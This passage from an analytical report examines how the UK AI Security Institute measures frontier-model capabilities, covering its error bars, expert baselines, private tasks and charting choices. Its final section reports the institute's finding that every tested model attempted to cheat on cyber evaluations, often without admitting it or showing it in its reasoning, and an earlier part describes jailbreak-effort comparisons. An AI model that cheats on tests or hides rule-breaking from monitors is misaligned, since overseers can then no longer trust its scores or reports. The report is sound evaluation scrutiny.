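| Doubling every 4.7 months | Six tasks of eight hours or more, no total | 95% bands for each model's time horizon, no confidence interval for the doubling time |
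| Apprentice-level tasks, 50% | Ten runs, no number of tasks | At most a standard-error bar on the chart |
| Expert-level tasks, 73% (Mythos Preview) | Five runs, no number of tasks | None in the text |
| Biology answers, 60% above experts | More than 280 questions | At most a standard-error bar on the chart |
| Self-replication, 60% | 11 tasks | At most a standard-error bar on the chart |
| Gain from a better scaffold, nearly 10 points | 15 and 10 runs, no number of tasks | Bands of one standard error |
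| Help with laboratory protocols, 4.7 times the odds | No number of participants | Interval from 2.8 to 7.9, level not stated |
| Simulated network attack, 3 and 6 in 10 | Ten attempts per model | Lowest and highest number of steps |
| Jailbreak effort, 40 times greater | Two systems | None |

The missing confidence interval matters little for the biology claim, because with 280 questions the standard error on a score of 61% is at most about 3 points, and the model's lead over the experts is about 23 points. The self-replication score is much less certain. With 11 tasks, the standard error could be as large as 15 points, so a 95% interval could run from about 30% to 90%. Even so, the rise from under 5% is too large to be due to chance, and two models passed 60%.

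The jailbreak figure has the smallest sample of all. The AI Security Institute compared two systems released six months apart and recorded how long an expert took to find a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that worked across many requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

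With only one time for each system, nobody can calculate how much the result would vary if another expert tried, or if the same expert had started with a different idea. If we assume that an expert's chance of success is the same in every minute of the search, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600, so the figure of 40 has almost no precision. The second system was still very probably harder to break, especially since the known weakness was no longer enough to break it.

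The comparison also cannot show how fast safeguards are improving in general. The institute chose only two systems, and it reported that basic jailbreaks worked on some recent models while others took experts many hours to break. It warned that progress can look "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and types of misuse one measures. The institute says in its summary that the factor of 40 compares two models, so the figure is likely to mislead mainly when people repeat it without that detail.

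The institute's practice had improved by May 2026. For its post on the doubling time, it calculated bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data. For each model, it drew a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then drew runs within each task in the same way and recalculated the time horizon. It did this 1,000 times, and the chart shows the middle 50% and 95% of the results. Resampling both tasks and runs is the right choice here because it accounts for chance variation in both.

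The bands still leave out some of the uncertainty. They take the length assigned to each task as given, and they can't represent kinds of task that the suite lacks. Resampling six long tasks that a model always solves will never produce a failure. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like those based on the standard error, are too narrow on small test sets. The bands also apply only to individual models. For the doubling time, the institute instead gives a range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, which it calculated by leaving out one model at a time. This shows that the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, but it is a more limited check than a confidence interval.

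### HiBayES and the outside guidance

The institute replies directly to the objection in its Trends Report, cautioning that "small differences between data points should not be over-interpreted". Its researchers have also done more work on the statistics than most of the field. In one of the few outside comments on their methods, Miller noted that Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, calculates standard errors correctly, while Meta's report on its Llama 3 models did not always do so.

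In May 2025 the institute released HiBayES, which fits one statistical model to all the results at once, with runs nested within tasks and tasks within subject areas. The model uses data from similar groups to improve estimates for groups with little data, so an extreme score based on a few tasks moves towards the average. Luettgau and colleagues designed it for cases with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider conventional methods unreliable. Seven months later the institute still used the simpler formula by default for the error bars in its Trends Report.

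The simpler formula averages each task's runs before the analysis. The HiBayES paper warns that this discards variation and encourages overconfidence, but Miller recommends it. For a plain average with equal numbers of runs, Miller has the better case, because random variation between runs still adds to the spread between the task averages. HiBayES should help more when the number of runs differs between models, as it does in the cyber ranges, or when each group has only a few tasks.

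The paper's first example also overstates the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and HiBayES gave 95% intervals of 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues say the ordinary standard errors were much narrower and call them misleading. However, they compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which would be wider even if the two methods agreed perfectly. Multiplying the ordinary standard errors by 1.96 gives intervals of about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as those from HiBayES.

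Official guidance has since moved in a similar direction. AI 800-3, a publication by the American standards agency NIST, compared simple formulas with a related family of statistical models. It found that the models give similar scores and estimate uncertainty more efficiently when analysts specify them well, though they require more assumptions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a rule for ending tests early, uses HiBayES to check whether the shorter test leads to the same conclusions as a full 2,000 trials.

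Advice on minimum sample sizes varies with the purpose. The statistics package mentioned above does not report statistics for fewer than 15 data points, which would rule out the 11 self-replication tasks and the ten attempts at a cyber range. Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points reliably. Under similar assumptions, ten runs of each of 95 tasks would detect a difference of roughly ten points. The narrow cyber suite is therefore large enough to show the progress of the past two years, but too small to rank models that score within a few points of each other.

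For the cyber ranges, the obvious remedy is more attempts. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding runs until the interval is as narrow as the tester needs, and claiming a difference only when two intervals do not overlap. To measure a success rate of about 30% to within ten percentage points either way, the institute would need around 80 attempts per model, each with up to 100 million tokens, which would be expensive. Printing the number of tasks beside each score would take almost no effort and would not help anyone carry out an attack. The institute already does the equivalent for its surveys, where it states that 2,028 people took part.

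## Human baselines: what "expert level" is measured against

Many of the institute's headline figures compare models with people, so a poor human baseline can make a figure misleading even if the model was measured perfectly. In biology and chemistry, the institute compares a model's score with the scores of experts who answered the same questions. It rates cyber tasks by the years of experience a person would need to solve them. It bases the doubling time on the hours an expert would take to complete a task. A model can reach "expert level" on one of these measures and fall well short on another.

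Hardly any outside critics have examined the institute's baselines. Most of the objections below come from general work on AI evaluation, the institute's own caveats, or arithmetic on its published numbers.

### Converting the biology and chemistry claims

The AI Security Institute's headline biology score is about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' 38%. A reader who took the 60% for percentage points would get 98%. The same mistake is easier to notice in the institute's claim about troubleshooting (working out why an experiment has failed). There it reports scores almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%, or about 84%, whereas adding the two numbers gives an impossible 134%.

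| Test | Experts' score | Model's lead, as stated in the text | Model's absolute score | Lead a perfect score would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 60% | About 61% | 163% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | No figure | Not known | 108% |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | Almost 90% | About 84% | 127% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | No figure | Not known | 163% |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Ahead, no figure | Above the experts | 138%, 108% and 56% |

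Relative scores look most impressive where experts do badly. On the image task, where the expert baseline is 64%, even a perfect model would score only 56% higher than the experts.

Expressing a model's lead as a percentage of the human score magnifies errors in the baseline. In its summary of the findings, AISI wrote that biology PhD holders average 40–50% on the biology questions, but the chart beside it shows 38%. The range probably covers both subjects, since the full report uses it for the two tests together. If biologists really scored 50%, the same answers would put the model 22% ahead of them instead of 60%.

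The claim that models outscore the experts is more secure than the claimed size of their lead. It would be wrong only if the true biology baseline were above 61%, at least 23 points higher than the institute measured. The 2.7-fold rise in models' scores since 2022, from 0.6 to 1.6 times the experts' score, would be the same whatever the experts scored. A baseline that was too low would mainly affect the date when models overtook the experts, which the institute puts at the beginning of 2024.

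### Who the experts were

The main text of the Trends Report describes the baseline group as PhD holders in relevant topics. A chart caption widens this to include "equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know which pathogens worry governments but very little about laboratory technique, which the questions also cover. Including such people would probably lower the baseline and make the models look better by comparison. The institute doesn't say how many of them took part, or how many experts there were in total.

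In a May 2024 post, AISI (2024) gave more detail about an earlier exercise, which compared five models with experts on more than 600 biology and chemistry questions. The experts knew the question format, could search the web, and had up to an hour per question. Two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question on advanced chemistry and on automating biology. For advanced biology, 11 experts each answered a subset of the questions. Most models performed about as well as the experts.

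An hour with web access is generous and should raise the baseline. Weak incentives would lower it, because an expert with no reason to try hard may stop after ten minutes. The post doesn't mention pay or bonuses. These details may not apply to the 2025 baselines, which used different question sets.

With so few people, one unusually good or bad expert can move the result. Suppose the same three people answered every biology question, and individual experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of their average would be 10/√3, or about 6 points, and a 95% interval around 38% would run from about 27% to 49%. A model scoring 61% would still be ahead, but its relative lead could be anywhere from 23% to 128%, so the published figure of 60% would be very imprecise. Error bars based on the number of questions leave out this uncertainty because they treat the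 experts' score as exact.

Well-chosen experts can still score low on a test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* cites a virology test on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although they had internet access and answered only questions in their own sub-areas. The AI Security Institute doesn't say whether it matched questions to its experts' specialities. SecureBio, another organisation that tests models on biology, often gives its experts only a subset of the questions, which makes it possible to match them.

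Experts tend to score lower on questions outside their speciality, which widens the model's lead. The comparison is fair if the claim is about breadth, since a model that knows every branch of biology fairly well knows more than any single biologist. But a laboratory with a hard question would ask the right specialist, and the institute's figures don't show that models beat specialists in their own fields.

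Giving models and experts different tools can bias a comparison in either direction. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a framework for comparing AI systems with people, says both should get the same instructions, answer format and tools. In a 2024 joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with UK AISI, the US AI Safety Institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions with an existing expert baseline. The experts had used outside tools on the questions about DNA and protein sequences. On those questions, the model scored significantly below the experts when it had no tools, but slightly above them when it had a programming tool and sequence software. The Trends Report doesn't say whether models could search the web when they answered its questions. If they couldn't and the experts could, the comparison favoured the experts.

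The institute could settle much of this without revealing any questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks testers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and field, how they were recruited, and the test conditions. The Trends Report gives the qualifications and scores, but not how many people took part or how they were recruited. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly recommends that regulators require disclosure of the credentials and pay of the people who write the hardest questions, but accepts that the questions themselves may stay private.

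One of the institute's comparisons with experts has no published baseline. The Trends Report lists writing protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) among the tasks on which models now outperform PhD-level experts. In *Long-Form Tasks* (December 2024), Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink described the institute's method for testing this and acknowledged that it would benefit from an expert baseline. They also set the threshold for a workable protocol with advice from only a few experts. The institute may have collected a baseline since then, because one chart in the report shows protocol scores relative to experts. However, the report's detailed account of the protocol results gives scores on a ten-point scale, with no expert score for comparison.

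SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* points out that experts write the questions and check the answers, so even the best experts can't supply a reliable answer key once models know more than they do. A score of 61% on the biology test still appears to leave room for improvement, but some of the marks missing from the 84% score in troubleshooting could be due to faults in the key.

### Ten years of experience

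The cyber difficulty levels go back at least to the institute's 2024 tests, which used a scale from 0 to 6. US AISI and UK AISI defined level 1 as a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer new to security. An apprentice had one to three years of professional experience, a practitioner had three to ten, and an expert was a veteran with deep knowledge of several areas. The top two levels were for state hackers, and none of the tasks were that difficult.

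The person who wrote or adapted a task proposed its rating, and an in-house researcher then adjusted the ratings for consistency. For the 15 of the 47 tasks that came from a public competition, the reviewers also knew how human competitors had performed. The other 32 ratings depended on their judgement. The institute has not published results from people with one, five or ten years of experience attempting the tasks, so there is no direct evidence that the levels distinguish between these groups. Models look more capable than they are if reviewers rate tasks too high, and less capable if they rate them too low.

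Scores by level are also sensitive to small changes in a suite of this size. In November 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36% of 14 apprentice-level tasks with ten attempts at each. A month later, in US AISI's (2024) report on OpenAI's o1 model, the same version of Claude scored 46% on 13 apprentice-level tasks. The report doesn't explain the difference, but it would arise if Claude solved one more task and one unsolved task were removed.

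Even if the ratings are right and a task takes a person ten years of experience, a model that solves it may lack much of what a person learns in ten years. People acquire rare knowledge slowly and pick up many other skills on the way. A model can absorb the rare knowledge from its training data and still lack some of the basics, which would be unlikely in a human expert. In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a practitioner-level task but managed one of the non-expert tasks in only one of ten attempts. In 2025 a model solved an expert-level task for the first time, yet the best models still failed apprentice-level tasks half the time.

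The 2025 claim is also about "any" expert-level task, so a single success could make it true. In December 2024 the suite had only two tasks at that level, and the institute hasn't said how many it had when a model first solved one. The result supports the claim that a model has solved a task rated as expert-level, but not that models hack as well as experts. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported the narrower claim, that a model had completed "an expert level cyber task", but repeated the government's mistaken "up to 10 years".

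By April 2026 the evidence was much stronger. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which a single lucky success cannot explain. AISI cautioned that even these tasks test only specific skills in isolation. A professional with ten years of experience can usually also combine those skills, choose a target and recover when a plan fails, but a rating given to one task at a time does not cover these abilities.

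### Hours of expert time

The hours a task takes are easier to check than years of experience, because testers can time a person doing the task. The AI Security Institute did this for over a third of the narrow cyber suite. If the suite has 95 tasks, as Resilient Cyber reported, up to 63 of them have only an estimated time. The institute has "only a few" timings for the six longest tasks. Its lengths for software tasks, including the hour-long ones that models now complete over 40% of the time, are all expert estimates.

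Models look more capable if the institute overestimates how long tasks take people, and less capable if it underestimates this. If every task took people half as long as the institute estimates, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon would fall from 16 minutes to 8. The doubling time would stay the same, but it would change if only the estimates for the longest tasks were wrong.

If testers record times only for people who finish, a hard task can look shorter than it is, because the data leave out those who gave up. The institute doesn't say how it treated failed attempts, or how it averaged several times for one task. The choice of average can matter. If one expert takes two hours and another takes eight, the ordinary mean is five hours, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is four.

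The baseline also depends on whose times the testers use. Peters (2025), a software engineer who applied METR's method to public cyber tasks, took many of his human times from hacking competitions, using the time the first team took to find the answer. A reader objected that this measures the fastest group instead of a typical expert, and Peters agreed. He estimated most of the remaining times with help from an AI model. His best model had a 50% horizon of six minutes in mid-2025, while the institute estimated over an hour for frontier models at about the same time. Peters allowed his models one attempt and no more than 25 tool uses, so the human times explain only part of the gap. His doubling time was still about five months, close to the institute's later figure.

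The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes another study that used elite teams' completion times as its baseline. AI agents had a 50% success rate on problems that took the top 1% of teams about 78 minutes. An ordinary professional would probably need longer, so the same agents would have a longer time horizon if measured against ordinary professionals.

US AISI called competition times a noisy measure and asked for more human baselines under controlled conditions. Its results also show that human time, however well measured, is a poor guide to how hard any single task is for a model. In all ten attempts, o1 solved a task that had taken the first human team 75 minutes, but it never solved one that had taken 29 minutes. Human time is still a useful guide to difficulty across many tasks, since models tended to do better on the ones that people solved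 faster.

The institute defends human baselines as a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. One alternative is for reviewers to rate difficulty, as the institute does for its cyber levels. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers another, predicting human completion times from how models perform. That would be cheaper, but a scale derived from models' performance is an awkward way to measure their progress. The link The Decoder reported between task length and token use supports the institute's case, because it suggests that human times capture something about difficulty for models too.

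The defence is convincing for the tasks that people attempted. It is weaker for the majority, where an expert's guess at the hours is a judgement much like a difficulty rating. Other researchers also have few measured times. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses human times from the Lyptus study, had real timings for only 36 of 127 short command-line tasks, and none of those tasks took more than six minutes.

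The lack of timings also affects the institute's critics. Bowley judged a human expert the better choice for the simulated network attack, but the institute's 20-hour figure for that attack is an estimate. A fair comparison would need several experts to attempt it, and a record of how many failed. Testing experts on the six longest tasks in the narrow suite would take a modest amount of work. The longest is estimated at 12 hours, so if the estimates are roughly right, five experts would need a combined total of at most 360 hours to attempt all six, or about nine working weeks for one person.

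## Undisclosed tasks and in-house benchmarks

The institute keeps the six longest cyber tasks private, so anyone who wanted to time experts on them would need its help. Its biology and chemistry questions are also private. Outsiders can't read a question to judge whether it is fair, or run the suite on a model of their choice.

Complaints about private tests are common in AI evaluation, but few critics have aimed them at the UK AI Security Institute. A group of Oxford researchers cited the institute's work when they made this complaint. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, criticised the UK institute by name in 2024, mostly on other grounds.

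### What the institute withholds and what it releases

The AI Security Institute left the details of high-risk tasks, and some of its methods for running them, out of the Trends Report to prevent misuse. It also left out the names of models and companies because it wanted to show general trends rather than compare developers.

The institute is more open about its software. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) announced the free release of Inspect, the institute's testing software. The institute later released Inspect Cyber, a framework for building tests in which a model acts as a hacker. In June 2026 AISI released an Engineering Playbook and more of the software behind its evaluations. It has also published papers on its self-replication benchmark and its cyber ranges. Outside teams can use this material to copy how the institute runs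 a test, but they have to supply their own tasks.

| Figure | What an outsider can check | What an outsider could repeat | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber task length, doubling every 8 or 4.7 months | The general method, which METR published | The same method on public tasks | The tasks, their lengths and the success rates |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks, 50% | The definition of the level | Nothing directly | The tasks, their ratings and the models |
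| Biology answers, 60% above experts | The conversion to absolute scores | A similar comparison on public questions | The questions, the marking and the experts' scores |
| Self-replication, 60% | The paper on the benchmark | Similar tests built from the paper | The results and the choice of 11 tests |
| 32-step network attack | The paper on the ranges and the number of completed attempts | A similar attack, given access to the same model | What happened in each attempt |
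| Jailbreak effort, 40 times greater | The division of seven hours by ten minutes | Nothing, because the systems are unnamed | The systems, the attacks and the times |

Ministers rarely quote the findings that are easiest to check. For example, the institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. It used a public index from Artificial Analysis and METR's time horizons, so anyone can redo the comparison.

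The institute reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate or comparison-group result. The heavier users may also simply have been more motivated. The institute says it hopes to publish more of this work.

### The argument against secrecy

The case against private tests rests on four premises.

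1. A score is informative only if the tasks are free of errors, represent the ability in question, and were not picked to produce a particular result.
2. Competent and honest testers sometimes get these things wrong.
3. Outsiders can discover such mistakes only by examining the tasks and the full results.
4. For its cyber suite and its biology questions, the institute publishes neither.

If all four are true, outsiders have to accept the scores on the institute's authority.

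Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, and testers themselves supply evidence for the second. The UK institute belongs to an international network of government bodies that test AI. The network's *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) warns that bugs and wrong settings can distort results in ways that averages don't reveal. It advises evaluators to read the records of individual runs, especially failures and odd results. The cheating that the UK institute found in its own cyber tests is one such fault.

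The third premise is too strong. Readers can see the mismatch between the institute's May and July time-horizon figures from the published numbers alone. Outside teams can also test the trend with their own tasks, as Lyptus Research did. However, a similar result from other tasks would not reveal a faulty answer key or apprentice-level tasks that the institute had rated too high.

The fourth premise is true for the public, but government and the companies saw most results before December 2025. Seeing a result is different from examining the test that produced it, however. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that outsiders can check roughly whether the cyber trend is plausible but depend on the institute for the individual scores. When the Trends Report came out, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called it the "most robust public evidence from a government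 body" on the pace of AI, according to the UK government. That may be true, but readers can do little to check how robust the evidence is.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that in most machine-learning research, more consequential claims require more disclosure, but that in AI safety the reverse is often true. One of their examples is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK institute published its own evaluation, yet they describe outside reproduction of the safety-relevant claims as still "structurally unavailable".

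Much of that criticism concerns Anthropic, which had redacted parts of its risk report. Vishwarupe and colleagues are also mainly worried about claims that a model is safe enough to release. They treat a bare score differently, unless someone uses it to support a decision. The institute's figures are mostly bare scores, but it was founded to inform government, so this exception applies to its scores more often than to those from an academic benchmark.

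### Misuse and leaks into training data

The first reply to the argument is that publication could help people do harm. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. The Canadian AI Safety Institute makes a similar point in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). It notes that useful tests in these areas may need detailed questions and answers on making weapons or carrying out cyber attacks.

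The security argument for keeping tasks undisclosed is convincing for biology and chemistry, but less so for the cyber tasks that came from a public competition, because attackers could already find them.

The other reply is that published tasks may end up in the data that companies use to train later models. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill. Testers can put a marker called a canary string in a published test to help developers find the test and remove it from their training data, but the Canadian institute doesn't consider this reliable. It adds that developers could use even part of a test to generate similar practice questions, and concludes that testers have to withhold a large share of their questions to reduce the risk substantially.

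Leaks would be especially damaging to a trend because only models trained after the leak would benefit, making progress look faster than it was. If ten of the 95 cyber tasks leaked, later models could gain up to about 10 percentage points without any improvement in skill. Keeping the tasks private makes the institute's doubling time more credible in this respect, but also harder to check.

Secrecy doesn't eliminate the risk. Tasks from public competitions may already be in the training data. Unless the institute runs a model on its own machines, it uses an API, which sends the text of each task to the model's developer or a hosting provider. NAAIMES lists data retention as one of the differences between providers. Secrecy therefore protects better against accidental leaks onto the web than against a company that wanted to study the tests.

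Neither reply justifies withholding basic facts about the tests. An attacker would learn nothing useful from the number of expert-level tasks, the number of biologists in the baseline, or the rule for choosing which results to chart. Naming the models wouldn't reveal any tasks either. The institute named models in 2024 and again in 2026, when it put GPT-5.5 in the title of a post. Companies may object more to appearing in a ranking than to a report on one model, but the institute has not given that as a reason.

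Anonymity also prevents readers from comparing scores for the more than 30 models behind the Trends Report with those reported by developers. NAAIMES advises evaluators to make this comparison and to investigate large differences, because a faulty setup can make a model perform badly. Readers can make the comparison for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Which results reach the charts

The institute could give a misleading picture by charting only some of its results, even if every task were sound. The following points come from captions in the Trends Report and from calculations using its published numbers.

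One chart covers a cyber range in which models had to find nine flags, or hidden strings, in sequence. The AI Security Institute shows results for only the first three. Models increasingly found the easiest of these but rarely found the other two, and the institute concluded that models still struggled with multi-step attacks. Results for the remaining six flags would probably strengthen that conclusion if later stages are harder, but readers can't tell whether they are. The institute also tested each flag in isolation, so the chart doesn't show whether any model could find all three in sequence.

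The report's opening figure summarises progress in cyber skills, autonomy, and chemistry and biology. Its caption describes the tasks in each area as "representative subsets of our full suite". The institute doesn't explain how it chose the subsets or how large they are. They may well be representative, but nobody outside the institute can see the tasks to check.

The institute reports how many tests its self-replication figure covers, so the possible effect of using a subset can be calculated. If each test counts equally, a score of 60% on the 11 tests used could correspond to anything from 33% to 78% on all 20, depending on how models did on the other nine. The improvement is better supported than the score itself, because the score on the 11 tests rose by about 55 points, which would still be a rise of about 30 points across all 20 if models made no progress on the other nine.

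The charts also plot only the best result so far, so a lucky score can raise the line. Suppose the institute had tested 30 equally capable models on 24 apprentice-level tasks, with ten runs each. Luck in the runs would give each score a standard error of at most about 3 points, and the highest score would be about 7 points too high on average. The line could therefore climb by several points without any real progress, but not by the 41 points the institute reported.

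A line of best results is appropriate for estimating what a well-equipped attacker could do with the best model available. Readers can learn little from it about typical models, and because the names are removed, they can't tell whether one company or several produced the gains.

The institute has also published results that are not alarming. In the same report, it wrote that models struggled to design plasmids (small circles of DNA) from start to finish, and that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot became no more misinformed than people who searched the internet. An institute that wanted only to frighten its readers would probably have left these findings out, but they don't show how it chose the tasks for each chart.

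### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism and what has changed

Much of the best-known criticism of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is older than its headline figures. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It said companies could manipulate tests by training on them or choosing which ones to use, and could give AISI one version of a model and release another. It also questioned how much testers could learn through an API without seeing the training data, and cited press reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested.

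Their main proposal was that Parliament give the institute legal powers to compel access and to block unsafe releases. These powers would help the institute test more models but would not make its cyber suite easier for outsiders to check.

Two months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and found no agreed set of methods for evaluating models. It suggested that policymakers and regulators could keep the details of some tests confidential to limit gaming. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the UK institute's most prominent critic, therefore supported part of the secrecy that others object to. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* also cites gaming as the reason the UK institute keeps some of its methods confidential.

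Since then, the institute has tested many more models, published its trends and reported results for named models, sometimes for more than one version. Its access still depends on APIs and companies' consent, and that access looked less secure in September 2026. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter from the institute saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. Politico, citing anonymous sources, had reported that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them.

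According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister confirmed in October that the newest models were being tested. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list them all. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Gaps in access could distort the trend. If the institute can't test the best model, its trend line stays flat until it tests another model that beats the record, and progress looks slower than it is. Testing the missed model later would correct most of the distortion, because the institute plots models by release date. But a company that has updated the model in the meantime may no longer offer the original version.

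### Different institutes, different tests

Another complaint is that national institutes use different methods. Raconteur, a British business publication, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had repeated their objections to the lack of standardisation between the UK institute and its American counterpart. It quoted neither company, so the details of their objections are unclear. The two institutes had worked together to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two models whose published results the article discusses.

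Different methods make it hard to compare a British score with an American one. They are less of a problem for tracking a trend, which requires the institute to keep its own methods consistent over time. Some variety is useful, because agreement between two different tests is better evidence than the same test run twice. The Canadian institute also warns that rigid standards could encourage gaming.

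The international network published its guidance on automated tests in July 2026. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is intended for organisations that assess AI models for governments and businesses. Its advice bears on several objections to the UK institute's figures. It recommends that evaluators mark all models by the same criteria, adjust their setup using questions other than those they report results for, keep full logs, and state the uncertainty of their results. It allows them to vary the prompts and settings between models if they aim to find the most that each model can do.

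NAAIMES excluded agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps. That leaves out the cyber suite, the network attack and the self-replication tests. It also excluded uplift studies and attacks on safeguards, so the jailbreak figure is also outside its scope. The biology questions are the only headline test within that scope, and even there the network gave no advice on building a test or interpreting the results. It noted that many of its practices also apply to agentic tests but referred readers elsewhere for the details.

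The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network would next work on further guidance, particularly on agents. Until that guidance appears, the institute can't answer criticism of its doubling time by pointing to an agreed international standard.

### Ways to check without publishing everything

Using a reporting checklist would be the easiest improvement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 items, some of which are alternatives. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assessed three AI model reports against it, all written before the checklist existed. The biology result in the Trends Report would do moderately well on the checklist. The institute states roughly how many questions there were, what form they took, and how many times each model answered them. It doesn't state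 the exact version of the model or which model marked the answers, and it doesn't give an example question with an answer.

A checklist improves reporting but doesn't show whether the test is good. *STREAM* acknowledges that even a very detailed report may not allow others to repeat a private test.

Sample tasks would tell readers a little more. Where real tasks are too dangerous to publish, the Canadian institute suggests made-up examples and a description of how the testers built and checked the full set. But the UK institute would choose the samples, and would naturally pick good ones.

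An outside auditor could avoid this problem by choosing tasks at random. If a fifth of the 95 cyber tasks had serious faults, an auditor who examined ten would have about a 91% chance of picking at least one faulty task. Finding all ten sound would make widespread faults unlikely, though it would not prove that the rest were sound. *STREAM* recommends that companies show sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and include its statement in their reports. For the UK institute's own results, another member of the network could do this.

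Vishwarupe and colleagues propose something similar for research papers. Where publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material, and the researchers would publish a summary and explain what they had left out. If even that was impossible, the claim could appear only as context, not as evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold. The proposal is for a scientific conference and does not bind a government institute, but by its standard the cyber scores would need an outside review before anyone used them as evidence that a model had crossed such a threshold.

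Auditors could more easily detect selective reporting if the institute had recorded its plans in advance. NAAIMES calls this preregistration in its glossary and describes it as best practice, with evaluators documenting and approving their experiments and a draft report before they start testing. The institute could file such a plan with the auditor, including which flags and subsets it intended to chart, without publishing any tasks.

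The institute could also publish the same models' scores on a public cyber benchmark alongside those on its private suite. If both scores rose together, outsiders would have more reason to trust the private result. If only the public score rose, the public benchmark's questions might have leaked into training data. The institute would have to name the models so that others could repeat the public test.

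Some of the private tasks may also no longer need to be secret. Mythos Preview already solves the six longest every time, so a leak could hardly raise stronger models' scores on them. The institute would still have to decide whether publishing a task could help an attacker. If a task was harmless, experts could try it and see whether it takes as long as the institute estimated.

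## Scoring and realism: what a passed test shows

Even if an outside auditor found every task sound, a model's passes could still mislead in two ways. The score may be wrong, because the model used a forbidden shortcut or a lenient grader accepted a wrong answer. The result may also lack external validity, since a model that passes on a simplified network without cheating can still fail on a real one. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from the institute, but a named critic has estimated the cost of one of its cyber results, and outside researchers have run a laboratory trial relevant to its biology claims.

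### Cheating in the cyber tests

In a capture-the-flag task, a model may hack only within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post from July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. This definition does not require an intent to deceive. A language model acting as an automated monitor read the record of each run and marked whether the tested model had tried to cheat at any point.

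All five models in the study tried to cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* gives 475 runs per model, which would be five runs at each of the 95 tasks that Resilient Cyber counted in the narrow suite. The percentages below and the count for GPT-5.4 come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The other counts are calculated from the percentages.

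| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Number out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

That makes 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. AISI doesn't say how many of them ended with the model finding the flag, or how many it first scored as successes. It says that staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. If so, the study doesn't lower any published score. In the worst case, where every one of these runs wrongly counted as a pass, GPT-5.4's score would be 14 percentage points too high and Mythos Preview's 8 points too high. The true error is probably much closer to zero, because many attempts at cheating fail and a model that tries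 a shortcut may then solve the task properly.

The manual review is hard for outsiders to assess. AISI checked its monitor against known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases it missed, but the post doesn't give the estimate and describes the published percentages as lower bounds. The models' own accounts also give reviewers little help. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of its cases.

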